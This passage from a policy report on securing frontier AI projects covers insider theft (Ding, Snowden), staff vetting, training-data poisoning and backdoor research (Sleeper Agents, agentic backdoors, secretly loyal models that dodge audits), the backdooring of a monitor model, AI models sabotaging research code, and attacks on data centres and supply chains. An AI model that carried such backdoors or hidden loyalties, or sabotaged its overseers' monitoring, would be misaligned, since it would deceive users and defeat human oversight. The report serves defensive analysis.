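Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented company. One team has developed a recipe that greatly reduces the computing power needed for training. Dr Chen, who works on another team, has to decide which training data to collect next and needs to know how the recipe responds to different data. If the company has no compartments, she asks on its chat system. A colleague pastes the whole recipe into a channel that dozens of people can read, and she saves it to her laptop. An attacker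 then needs only one of those people's accounts to get the recipe.

At ISL2, Dr Chen's manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary instead of the recipe. At ISL3, the summary goes through a logged channel, and monitoring software raises an alert because the two teams have never exchanged material. At ISL4, two people must approve the transfer, and her copy contains a hidden marker that would identify it if it leaked. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer checks it, and two people hand it over on a removable drive.

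At the highest level, a foreign agency that recruits Dr Chen learns only what her own team knows, so it has to recruit someone else to get the recipe. But a question she could have settled in a minute on chat might take days. AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, and strict compartments prevent that. The example explains how the controls should work, but it is not evidence that they do.

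The experts agreed on the basic measures at ISL1 and ISL2, and according to the study, many developers probably already have them. ISL3 resembles what security-conscious defence contractors do. The experts disagreed about the costlier physical measures. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproof and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most from intelligence agencies thought them essential against states. ISL4 and ISL5 may take years of preparation and need government help, since a company can't issue security clearances.

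### Linwei Ding and Google

The best-documented insider theft of AI secrets was by Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. His work gave him access to confidential information about the data centres where Google trains large models. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said that he copied files to his personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023.

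The files covered Google's custom AI chips and network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They would be very useful to a company that wanted to build machines for training AI models, though they did not explain how to train a particular model.

Meanwhile, by about June 2022, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young company in China. He visited Rongshu later that year, and in 2023 he founded his own company there, Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large models. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, a Zhisuan document mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

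Prosecutors said Ding did not tell Google about either company. While he was promoting Zhisuan in China, he had an intern use his Google badge so he would appear to be at the office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer.

Accounts of how much he took vary with the stage of the case. Mint reports more than 500 files, while NDTV Profit says that the 2025 indictment raised the figure to more than 1,000 and that the trial evidence covered more than 2,000 pages.

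In March 2024 a grand jury indicted Ding on four counts of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. A new indictment in February 2025 raised the total to 14: seven counts of trade-secret theft, each with a maximum of ten years in prison, and seven of economic espionage, each with a maximum of fifteen. In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury found him guilty on all 14 counts.

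Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that prosecutors had not proved this and threw out all seven espionage convictions, as reported in Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the seven convictions for trade-secret theft.

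The timing of the evidence probably mattered. In late 2023, Ding applied to a government-backed scheme in Shanghai for attracting overseas experts, and The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) reports that he offered to help China build world-class computing infrastructure. But the uploads had ended months before he applied, and the judge's ruling concerned what he knew and intended between May 2022 and April 2023.

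On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. He also fined Ding $25,000 according to NDTV Profit, or $2,500 according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The standard sentencing range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October 2026 the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

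Ding uploaded files for nearly a year despite whatever monitoring Google had. He was sending them to a Google service, which may have looked more ordinary than sending them to an outside company. At ISL3, a system that monitors for sensitive files leaving the company or a check on unusual copying might have caught him. At ISL4, Google would have required him to disclose outside relationships that could create a conflict, and a fingerprint reader would have prevented the use of the borrowed badge.

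Ding was also easier to prosecute than many insiders would be, because he copied documents and left records of it. An engineer who memorised the main ideas and explained them to a new employer would leave much less evidence.

### Edward Snowden and the NSA

Edward Snowden had passed a government background check of a kind that companies can't carry out. He was an American citizen who had worked for the CIA and held a top-secret clearance. In 2013 he was working at an NSA site in Hawaii for Booz Allen Hamilton, a private contractor. He had also been a systems administrator, a job that often gives broad access to other people's files.

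Snowden copied classified documents, flew to Hong Kong and gave many of them to journalists. Their first reports appeared in June 2013 and revealed, among other things, that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. In 2016 the US House intelligence committee said he had taken about 1.5 million documents. Prosecutors charged him with theft of government property and two offences under the Espionage Act. He travelled to Russia, where he later became a citizen, and he has never stood trial.

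Snowden said he wanted to expose surveillance he believed was wrong. A background check looks mainly for crimes, debts and foreign ties, so it is poorly suited to finding someone who will later object to the work. A trusted way to report concerns, which RAND recommends starting at ISL2, may help more with such people, but it would not help with an employee who plans to start a business in China.

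The NSA then changed its controls. Anne Neuberger, who became the agency's chief risk officer after the leaks, described the changes in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). "We had to recognize that trusted insiders could pose real threats," she said. Two authorised people now have to approve decisions that involve sensitive data or high-risk tasks. The agency also monitors staff for unusual behaviour and uses independent audits to find breaches of its security rules.

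Two-person approval matters most for people like systems administrators, who can otherwise copy files and perhaps hide the traces. Under the rule, an insider has to deceive or recruit a colleague. The rule does little to protect information that people read at work and remember.

The NSA is one of the most secretive agencies in the US government, yet it introduced these controls only after one of the largest leaks in its history. This is a reason to doubt that a state-run AI project would start with strong protection against insiders. Neuberger's account shows what a government agency can require of its staff, but it includes no figures on how many later thefts the changes prevented.

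### How companies and governments control their staff

The table below uses different kinds of evidence for companies and the US government. The company entries are recommendations from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, which companies may not follow. The government entries combine Neuberger's account and AI Frontiers' description of vetting and secure sites with the general rules for clearance holders.

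| Control | Company, with the level at which RAND recommends it | US government |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring checks | Screening for relevant roles (ISL3) | Checks of criminal and financial records, sometimes with interviews of friends and family or a polygraph test |
| Compartments | Informal (ISL2), then formal (ISL3) | Standard for highly classified work, with few people allowed into several areas |
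| Monitoring | Software that learns each person's normal behaviour and flags changes (ISL3) | Monitoring for unusual behaviour, with independent audits at the NSA |
| Two-person approval | For the most sensitive insights (ISL4) | For sensitive data and high-risk tasks at the NSA since Snowden |
| Leaving the job | Loss of all access, return of devices and a reminder of confidentiality agreements (ISL2) | Loss of access, and a lifelong duty of secrecy backed by criminal law |
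| Foreign travel | Prior approval (ISL4), with a possible ban for some roles (ISL5) | Clearance holders must report trips in advance |

A company could adopt most of these controls by writing them into its employment contracts. Without the state's help, it can separate teams, monitor its own computers and require two people to approve a transfer. It would find it harder to match the government's hiring checks, because government investigators can consult official records and intelligence that a private employer can't see.

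The difference is also large when people change jobs. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law still forbids employees to take confidential methods with them but lets them use their general skill and experience. It can be very hard to distinguish that skill from a secret method someone carries in their head. Someone who leaves a classified programme may also join a competitor, but disclosing the programme's secrets remains a crime.

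Criminal law deters only people who expect to stay within its reach. Snowden left the country before the first articles appeared. Ding stayed within reach and received a sentence of less than a year, though it might have been longer if the espionage convictions had stood.

A private project can also use government vetting. The US government already clears employees of private contractors, and Snowden was one of them. A company could therefore put a few cleared people in charge of its most sensitive work, if the government agreed to vet them.

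China has reportedly gone further than the United States in restricting its AI researchers' travel. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the AI company DeepSeek had restricted some employees' foreign travel. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, so they are weaker evidence than a published rule. If they are accurate, travel limits do not require a state-run laboratory, since DeepSeek is a private company. Such limits give foreign spies fewer chances to approach researchers, but they also keep researchers away from conferences where they learn about other groups' work.

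### What strict vetting does to recruitment

Many of the people a frontier project would most want to hire would find it hard to get a security clearance. AI Frontiers reports that, by some measures, nearly 50 per cent of top-tier AI research talent comes originally from China. The figure covers roughly the top fifth of researchers worldwide and assigns them to countries by where they took their first degree. It is not a count of Chinese citizens, and the share in American companies may well be different. Even so, a project that turned away everyone with close ties to China would lose a large part of the field.

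ISL5 would be stricter still about citizenship, limiting access to certain insights to people cleared by a single country, with no routine sharing with foreign staff. The United States normally grants clearances only to its own citizens, so even permanent residents would be excluded from this work. In June 2026, the government placed a similar restriction on users when it limited foreign nationals' access to some AI models.

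A citizenship rule would have kept Ding, a permanent resident, away from the files, but it would not have stopped Snowden or Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba, because both were US citizens. Nearly all the researchers it excluded would be innocent, and some would take their skills to a rival company or country.

Clearance is also slow for people who do qualify. According to AI Frontiers, the standard government check can take months or even years. If algorithms kept improving at their 2012 to 2023 rate, the computing power needed for a fixed result would fall by almost two-thirds during a one-year wait. Some of the insights the check was meant to protect would be out of date before the new employee could see them. A project could give people less sensitive work in the meantime, but the best candidates might prefer an employer who let them start at once.

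The working conditions can drive away even people who pass vetting. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, housed scientists and their families at Los Alamos, an isolated town in New Mexico. The authorities monitored their communications and limited whom they could talk to about their work, but Soviet spies still got in. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go to a start-up instead. Scientists in the 1940s had no similar job offers from private companies. A government could reduce this problem by requiring all frontier research to move to its own sites, but some researchers would then leave the field or the country.

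Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, thinks this objection overstates what strong security requires. He told AI Frontiers that SL5 would not force a whole organisation to work in a SCIF, because most work at an AI laboratory doesn't require direct access to a frontier model's full weights. Only the small groups that need such access would face the extreme restrictions. Everyone else could use the model through a narrow interface, live where they liked and work under much lighter rules.

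His reply is convincing for weights, because a researcher can improve a model without being able to copy it, but less convincing for methods, which researchers have to understand to use or improve. Nevo also co-wrote the study of insights, which concludes that protecting them requires broader restrictions on daily work than protecting weights does. Compartments can limit how many people know any one method, but somebody has to combine the methods into a working model. A project might therefore protect its weights with a few dozen cleared staff, but have to vet or exclude a much larger part of its research team to protect its methods to the same standard.

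## How a model can be tampered with during development

A saboteur may only need to change some data, code or settings, while a thief has to reach the model weights, read them and get them out of the building. In the best-known experiment on poisoned training data, the harmful text came to about 420,000 tokens, or less than 2 megabytes, roughly a millionth of the size of the two-terabyte model in the earlier example. Developers can't cap the amount of incoming data as they can with outgoing data, because training requires huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web.

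| Attacker's aim | Access needed | Size of the theft or change |
|---|---|---|
| Steal the weights | Ability to read a full copy, and a way to get it out | Up to 2 TB out |
| Poison text from the web | None inside the project | A few megabytes in the final training set |
| Poison the data for later training | An insider, an intruder or a data supplier | Often a few megabytes |
| Tamper with shared software | Control of a package that the project installs | A few lines of code |
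| Tamper with training code | Ability to get a change past reviewers | As little as one character |
| Falsify evaluation results | Control of the test software or the records | A few numbers |
| Replace the final weights | Ability to write to storage or servers | Up to 2 TB in |

### Whether sabotage alone could cause a catastrophe

Some AI safety researchers argue that sabotage could cause a catastrophe without any theft. Suppose no one can steal a company's model weights, but the company runs a powerful model that might act against it and uses a weaker model to check the powerful one's actions. A saboteur can disable that safeguard by planting a backdoor in the weaker model. If the powerful model is well behaved, the company will probably have fewer safeguards around it, and the saboteur could try to undo its safety training instead.

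This argument assumes that the model could do catastrophic damage by itself and that the saboteur is willing to let it. Most states would have good reason not to allow that, since they couldn't control the result and might be among the victims.

A state is more likely to want a model that works for it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which Chinese intelligence officers poison a popular coding agent in 2028 so that it adds subtle security flaws to American software. The attackers study the developer's data filters first, but they do not need to steal the model's weights. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies use the code, and the developer finds out only after nine months.

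Sabotage often needs less access than theft, but its results are much less certain. A thief succeeds as soon as they have a working copy of the model, whereas a saboteur's change has to get through the data filters, survive the later stages of training, escape notice in testing and still work once people are using the model. The saboteur may also have to start again when the developer trains a replacement. Sabotage alone could in principle cause a catastrophe, though no public experiment has demonstrated the whole sequence of steps.

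### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means adding examples to the training data so that the model learns something its developer didn't intend. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports what were then the largest experiments on poisoning pretraining, a model's initial training. Researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase, a harmless behaviour that is easy to measure.

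One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. If the number of documents needed stays constant, a larger data set makes poisoning easier because the attacker has more places to hide them.

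The figure of 250 documents may not apply to frontier models or to more complex behaviours. The largest model tested was more than 200 times smaller than Kimi K3, and producing gibberish is about as simple as a planted behaviour can be. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a useful assistant. In a related test, they taught a model to switch from English to German at a trigger, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

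There is some evidence that backdoors can survive post-training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained backdoors into models. One model wrote secure code when told that the year was 2023 and inserted flaws when told that it was 2024. Safety training failed to remove the backdoors, and training the model against its own bad behaviour could teach it to hide the backdoor better. But the researchers controlled the training and added the backdoors after pretraining, so they didn't show that an outsider could do the same by putting text on the web.

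Two studies from 2026 tested more of that route. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much text planted in public comment sections would end up in a training set. About 3.4 per cent of the pages sampled had comments. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments, and 5.5 per cent of those got through the quality filters. At these rates, about 0.13 per cent of attempts would succeed, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. An automated campaign could manage that. The estimate comes from simulations with one publicly documented set of filters, and a frontier company's filters may be stricter.

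Graf and colleagues added text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, to the training data of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. When this text made up 0.1 per cent of the data, it raised the largest model's preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data reduced that increase to 2.6 points. Fine-tuning removed more of the effect in the larger models than in the smaller ones.

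Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to carry out tasks on a computer, and planted a backdoor that made the model download and run an attacker's program. The poison was again 0.1 per cent of the data, and three stages of clean post-training followed. An attack counted as successful if the model ran the program at least once in 32 attempts at a request. When the trigger was ordinary text that a user's request might naturally contain, the attack succeeded on 13.1 per cent of requests for the smallest model, 51.9 per cent for the middle one and 92.7 per cent for the largest. With a rare trigger that the attacker would have to insert into the model's input, it succeeded on only 10.5 per cent of requests for the largest model. The poisoned models did as well as clean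 ones on ordinary tests and almost never ran the program without the trigger.

The two studies may disagree because they planted different things. Ordinary fine-tuning can easily shift a general opinion about aircraft makers, but it may not affect a response to a trigger that doesn't appear in the clean data. Both studies used small models and found opposite trends as models grow, so neither is a good guide to a frontier model.

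Hu and colleagues' results also suggest that it takes more poisoned documents to teach a model complex behaviour than simple behaviour. By their figures, 0.1 per cent of the data was about half a million documents. When they cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, ten times as many as were enough to make a model produce gibberish, the attack with the rare trigger worked on 1.4 per cent of requests. That result comes from a single training run.

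Data poisoning has already happened outside research experiments. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that ended up in the training data of DeepSeek's R1 model, and users could then bypass the model's safety rules. He worked alone and had no inside access to DeepSeek.

A saboteur might simply want to make a model worse. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that general quality falls as the share of corrupted text rises, and that the damage also depends on the model's size and how long it has trained. Developers would probably notice a large drop in their routine tests, whereas a backdoor stays hidden until someone uses the trigger.

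To protect the data, developers can record where each document came from, require two people to approve changes to the data set, and store a hash of every file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and even a tiny change produces a different code. Comparing hashes can reveal tampering that happens after collection, but not text that was already poisoned when the developer downloaded it, because the stored hash was calculated from the poisoned file.

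The remaining defence is to filter the training data, but filters have to be extremely accurate. If a filter caught 99.9 per cent of poisoned documents, an attacker who needed 250 to get through would have to plant 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that those documents would make up only about 0.0003 per cent of a 100-trillion-token training set, assuming that 250 are enough to poison a model trained on that much data. They also describe an experiment with poisoned fine-tuning data in which an AI judge couldn't pick out the bad examples even when told exactly how the attack worked. Developers can at least check whether anyone has tampered with the filters by adding known bad documents and seeing whether the filters catch them.

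### Shared software and training code

AI developers use much software they didn't write, including free packages maintained by volunteers. If an attacker takes over a package and adds malicious code to an update, that code runs inside the project as soon as an engineer installs it. It could steal passwords or quietly alter the training process.

Such an attacker can be very patient. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent about two years doing useful work on XZ Utils, a compression tool found in many versions of Linux, and became one of its maintainers. In 2024, the same account added a backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it after noticing that remote logins were taking about half a second too long.

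A project can restrict itself to approved versions of each package and compare their hashes with those the publisher lists. These measures would not have exposed the XZ backdoor, because a trusted maintainer had published the tampered version. A better check is to build the program from its public source code and compare the result with the published package, since part of the malicious XZ code was only in the package. A company could also write its own replacements, but flaws in software with few users tend to last longer because fewer people come across them.

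Changes to a project's own training code could waste computing power, weaken the safety training or make the model slightly worse. In 2019 OpenAI reported an accident in which a small coding mistake reversed the sign of the score used in training, so the process rewarded the text that people had rated worst. The model learned to write sexually explicit text while the researchers slept, and they found out only when the training had finished. A saboteur would choose something harder to notice, such as a fault that lowers performance by a few per cent and looks like bad luck. Banerjee and Aarne leave this kind of attack out of their analysis but think it quite plausible in an intense race between the United States and China.

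The most basic defence is to have a second person review every change and to keep a log that nobody can edit. Engineers can also run the new code on a small model and compare its progress with earlier runs. Repeating the full training run would be more convincing, but it is expensive. Even then, a small difference in the weights would not prove tampering, because two untampered runs rarely produce identical weights.

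AI models, as well as people, could sabotage development. Anthropic uses its models to help write research code and assess their successors, and warns that a model could plant bugs or design flawed experiments.

### Evaluation results and final weights

Developers use tests to decide whether a model is ready for release. Someone who changes the questions, the scoring software or the recorded results could make a dangerous model look safe, or persuade researchers to abandon a method that works. To detect this, a second team can test the same weights with its own questions and software. But if both teams use the same AI model to grade the answers, tampering with that model will mislead both. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* raises this problem for safety monitors and suggests that defenders may need to obtain monitoring from an independent source.

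Honest tests can miss a backdoor too. Evaluators who don't know the trigger are unlikely to type it by chance.

The last opportunity for sabotage comes after training, when an attacker could alter the weights or replace them with a version prepared elsewhere. Such tampering doesn't have to survive later training, but it requires access to well-guarded storage and is the easiest kind to check for. The developer records a hash of the approved weights, signs it with a secret key and regularly confirms that the servers are running the same file. Two people should have to approve any replacement. The developer should protect the model's settings in the same way, including the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, because an attacker could hide a trigger there.

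Hashes are much less useful while training is under way, because the weights change constantly and there is no fixed version to compare them with. Developers can save and sign regular checkpoints, but recording every step would take an enormous amount of storage. A matching hash also shows only that the model is the one the developer approved, not that it was trained on data free of poisoning.

### Secret loyalties

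A secret loyalty can be much broader than a backdoor, which usually ties one trigger to one action. Forethought describes a range from a model that takes a fixed action at a fixed trigger to one that uses its own judgement about when and how to help its hidden beneficiary. In *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee lists possible uses of secret loyalties, including manipulating public information, controlling military AI systems and staging a coup.

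Researchers have so far built only narrow secret loyalties into models. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned three models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters to favour a particular politician. If a user held extreme views that would help the politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. Otherwise, they behaved like normal assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the test conversations that met the conditions for triggering it, and in at most 2.5 per cent of those that didn't.

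Auditors who could only question the models found nothing unless they knew which politician to ask about. Even then, their best technique worked in 17 per cent of attempts. Inspecting the training data was more effective. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, an AI monitor reviewed a random sample of 100 and gave seven its highest rating for concern. Five of those seven were poisoned. The sample was small, however, and poisoned data would be far rarer in a real pretraining set. Tests of a model's internal activity may also help, since other researchers have used them to detect backdoors like those in *Sleeper Agents*.

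A loyalty of this kind was much harder to plant than a simple backdoor. The researchers needed fewer than 1,000 examples to make a model repeat a fixed phrase every time it saw a trigger, but about 60,000 to reach a 70 per cent success rate with the loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the awareness and independence to scheme on someone's behalf across many situations, though they expect this may change soon.

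The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that a deployed frontier model systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is a possible warning sign, but it doesn't show that anyone planted the behavior deliberately.

Three kinds of people could plausibly plant a secret loyalty:

- **A foreign agent** would have to break in or recruit someone on the staff, and then hide the work from everyone else. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely to tamper with AI models, because they have the motive, the money and experience of sabotaging other technology.
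- **A company executive** already has access and can explain unusual requests as business needs. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* adds that senior leaders can bypass security rules and use versions of the model that will help with anything. An executive might still need engineers to do the work, and any of them could talk.
- **An official** in charge of a state-run project would have similar advantages, and might also be able to classify the order. Staff could find it hard to tell an instruction to favour one leader from a legitimate requirement to obey the government.

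Two-person approval is a weaker defence against an executive or official, who may be able to choose both people.

### Detection in companies and in state projects

This comparison rests on how companies and state projects work, not on how often either has caught a saboteur.

Secrecy makes some of the checks more effective. An attacker who doesn't know how the data filters work will find it harder to write text that gets past them, and a state project could probably keep those details secret more easily than a company whose staff change jobs often. But a company with millions of users benefits from the chance that some of them will notice odd behaviour and complain publicly. They would probably notice a consistent political bias but miss a well-hidden trigger. A classified model would have far fewer users, and they might not be allowed to discuss what they notice with each other.

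Outside reviewers need to see the training data and weights as well as question the finished model. The auditors that six American companies have agreed to hire may therefore be of little use against secret loyalties if they can only test behaviour. Companies are reluctant to share their data and weights because these are trade secrets. A government could give cleared experts full access, but experts who answer to the official running the project would find it hard to report that official. A reviewer from the legislature or the courts would be more independent, but would still need clearance from the government. Some people argue that a single project would make secret loyalties easier to hide, partly because no rival laboratory could compare its own model with the project's.

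It is harder for one insider to tamper with a model unnoticed when different teams collect the data, write the filters and test the model, because the insider has to fool or recruit several people. A company racing its competitors has a reason to skip this separation, since it slows research. In a state project with strict compartments, a tester who notices something strange may not be cleared to see the data that would explain it. Banerjee and Aarne warn that dividing up the filtering work also concentrates power in the few people who understand the whole system. In either kind of project, those people are best able to plant a secret loyalty.

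## How data centres and their supply chains can be attacked

A saboteur can stop a project without touching its data or code by disabling the data centre where it trains its models. A data centre's most basic need is electricity. One Nvidia H100 processor, including its share of the server, uses about 1,340 watts, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). A site with 100,000 of them would need 134 megawatts for its computers, and up to 174 megawatts with cooling and other overheads.

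### What a training site depends on

A data centre draws electricity from the grid or from on-site generators, through transformers that lower the voltage. Batteries cover short power interruptions. Nearly all the electricity becomes heat, so if the cooling fails, the servers have to shut down within minutes. Fast network links connect the processors, which work in step on one training run, so a fault in a few processors can halt the rest.

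Most faults interrupt training for hours. Engineers fit a spare part and restart from the latest checkpoint. If the project saves a checkpoint every hour, a power cut destroys at most an hour of training. An outage lasts months when the owner can't quickly replace destroyed equipment. Manufacturers build large transformers to order and may take two years or more to deliver one. In April 2025, Harris and Harris wrote that many critical components were on back-order for years and that gas turbines had sold out. Damage to power or cooling equipment can therefore disable a site even if its servers survive, as Mint's *Decoded* points out.

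Few data centres have suffered a deliberate attack, so the table below relies on general engineering knowledge.

| What the site needs | Failure that usually costs hours or days | Failure that can cost months |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | A brief power cut | Loss of the substation that serves the site |
| Transformers | A safety switch that trips | Destruction of a large transformer with no spare |
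| Cooling | A broken pump or wrong setting | Destruction of the main chillers |
| Network links | A cut cable | Loss of specialised switches across the site |
| Chips | A few dead processors | Loss of thousands of processors |
| Firmware (a device's built-in software) | A bad update that engineers can reverse | Tampering that leaves nobody sure which machines are safe |
| Contractors | A late repair | Loss of the only firm that can service a key system |

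Some of these systems, such as the electricity grid, are outside the owner's site. An attack on the grid could shut down a data centre without anyone entering or hacking it. American agencies have assessed that Chinese state hackers were positioning themselves inside US infrastructure networks so they could disrupt those networks in a crisis, according to Police1's *Protecting America’s data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*.

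A six-month outage could decide a close race. If algorithms kept improving at their 2012 to 2023 rate, by the time the site reopened a rival would need about 40 per cent less computing power to get the same result. A company with several large sites would lose only part of its capacity. Harris and Harris add that a project might move its work to a less secure building to keep up, which would expose its weights to theft. They accept that a project not in a race could keep its weights in safe storage until it had rebuilt.

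### The $20,000 attack

Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, an American company that advises on AI and national security. For their report they interviewed more than 100 people over 12 months, including former special forces soldiers, intelligence officers, hackers who had worked for states, staff of leading AI companies, and executives who design and build data centres. In November 2024 they visited a working AI data centre with a team of former soldiers and intelligence professionals.

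A special forces operator told Harris and Harris that a strike costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of such a data centre. When they asked the site's head of security how long repairs would take, he replied, "A year? Six months at least." They value the site at $2 billion, about 100,000 times the cost of the attack. Elsewhere they estimate the cost at $20,000 to $30,000. They also say that a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of simple additions would block the cheapest versions of the attack.

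Outsiders can't check most of this. Harris and Harris leave out the component, the method and the name of the site, and the two men are anonymous. The operator's price assumed that the attacker had all the necessary parts, but the rest of that condition is redacted, so the price may not cover everything. Most of the security chief's explanation for the long delay is also redacted. Nothing in the published text indicates that anyone tested the attack. Leaving out the details is reasonable, since they could help an attacker, but without them the $20,000 figure is only one unnamed expert's estimate.

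The long repair time is easier to believe than the price, because shortages of transformers and similar equipment are well documented. Later writers have repeated the price without adding evidence. For example, Arnold (2025) cites it in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* when arguing for guarding the most dangerous models like nuclear facilities. Harris and Harris also found some of their sources through contacts they had made over four years, which may have favoured people who shared their concerns.

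Harris and Harris want people who have planned attacks for governments to examine new data centres at the design stage, when changes are cheap. Builders would start with prototypes as small as a single processor, let experts attack them, and fix the faults before building anything larger. The aim is to make attacks difficult enough that the government can identify who was responsible and threaten to retaliate, though Harris and Harris don't expect to make a site impenetrable.

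### Parts from China and chips from Taiwan

Harris and Harris report that the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that could be used for sabotage. They also write that some Chinese-made transformers are known to have contained hidden electronics, but their source is a Christian Broadcasting Network news story, not a technical examination. Making a part in China gives the Chinese government an opportunity to tamper with it, but isn't evidence that anyone has done so.

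A supplier can also do damage by delaying deliveries, without tampering with components. Data centre operators told Harris and Harris that some components have no supplier outside China. If Chinese manufacturers quietly supplied their own country's projects first, American buyers would wait longer and might blame ordinary shortages.

Another weak point is a small chip called a baseboard management controller. It sits on a server's main circuit board, monitors temperature and power, and keeps running when the server is off. It can also read the firmware that connects the hardware to the operating system. According to Harris and Harris, one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 per cent of these chips, so a successful attack on ASPEED could reach servers at many rival companies. They recommend developing a simpler chip that is easier to inspect, with guaranteed government purchases to create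 a market for it.

Most AI processors come from another Taiwanese company, TSMC. China claims Taiwan as its territory, so a war or blockade could cut off supplies without any attack on a data centre. TSMC makes chips in Arizona, but in April 2025 nearly all its capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, was in Taiwan. A packaging plant planned for Arizona was not due until 2028, when its capacity would equal only about a tenth of TSMC's planned capacity.

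Inspecting equipment as it arrives helps, but Harris and Harris say it is inadequate against a state that controls much of the supply chain, based on tampering methods described to them. No country controls every step of the supply chain for AI hardware, from mining the minerals to installing the finished part, but a former intelligence official told them that doing so was the only guaranteed defence.

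### Stuxnet

The best-known sabotage of a state-run, isolated site took place at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. The armed forces guarded the plant with anti-aircraft weapons, its main halls were underground, and an air gap separated its control systems from the internet. The plant enriched uranium in thousands of centrifuges, which are tall cylinders that spin extremely fast. From about 2007, attackers sabotaged the centrifuges with malicious software now called Stuxnet. Most researchers and journalists attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither government has formally acknowledged it.

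People with legitimate reasons to enter the plant helped Stuxnet cross the air gap, whether or not they knew they were carrying it. The security company Symantec traced later versions to five organisations in Iran, and researchers have since identified several of them as suppliers of industrial equipment or control systems. One of these suppliers' engineers could have carried the software in on a laptop or USB drive. Stuxnet used four zero-days in Windows, and digital certificates stolen from two Taiwanese companies made its files look trustworthy. In 2019, the journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had helped get an early version inside, but their sources were anonymous.

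Once inside, the software searched for the Siemens industrial controllers that ran the centrifuges. On most other machines it spread but did no physical damage. An early version closed valves to raise the pressure inside the centrifuges while showing operators recordings of normal readings. A later version made the rotors spin about a third too fast for 15 minutes, then weeks later slowed them almost to a stop for 50 minutes. It also hid its changes from engineers who inspected the controllers' code, and the failures looked like poor manufacturing or bad luck.

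A security company in Belarus discovered Stuxnet in June 2010, after it had spread far beyond Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. International inspectors had recorded the removals but not the cause. Iran's centrifuges often broke anyway, so Stuxnet may not have destroyed all 1,000. In November 2010, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges.

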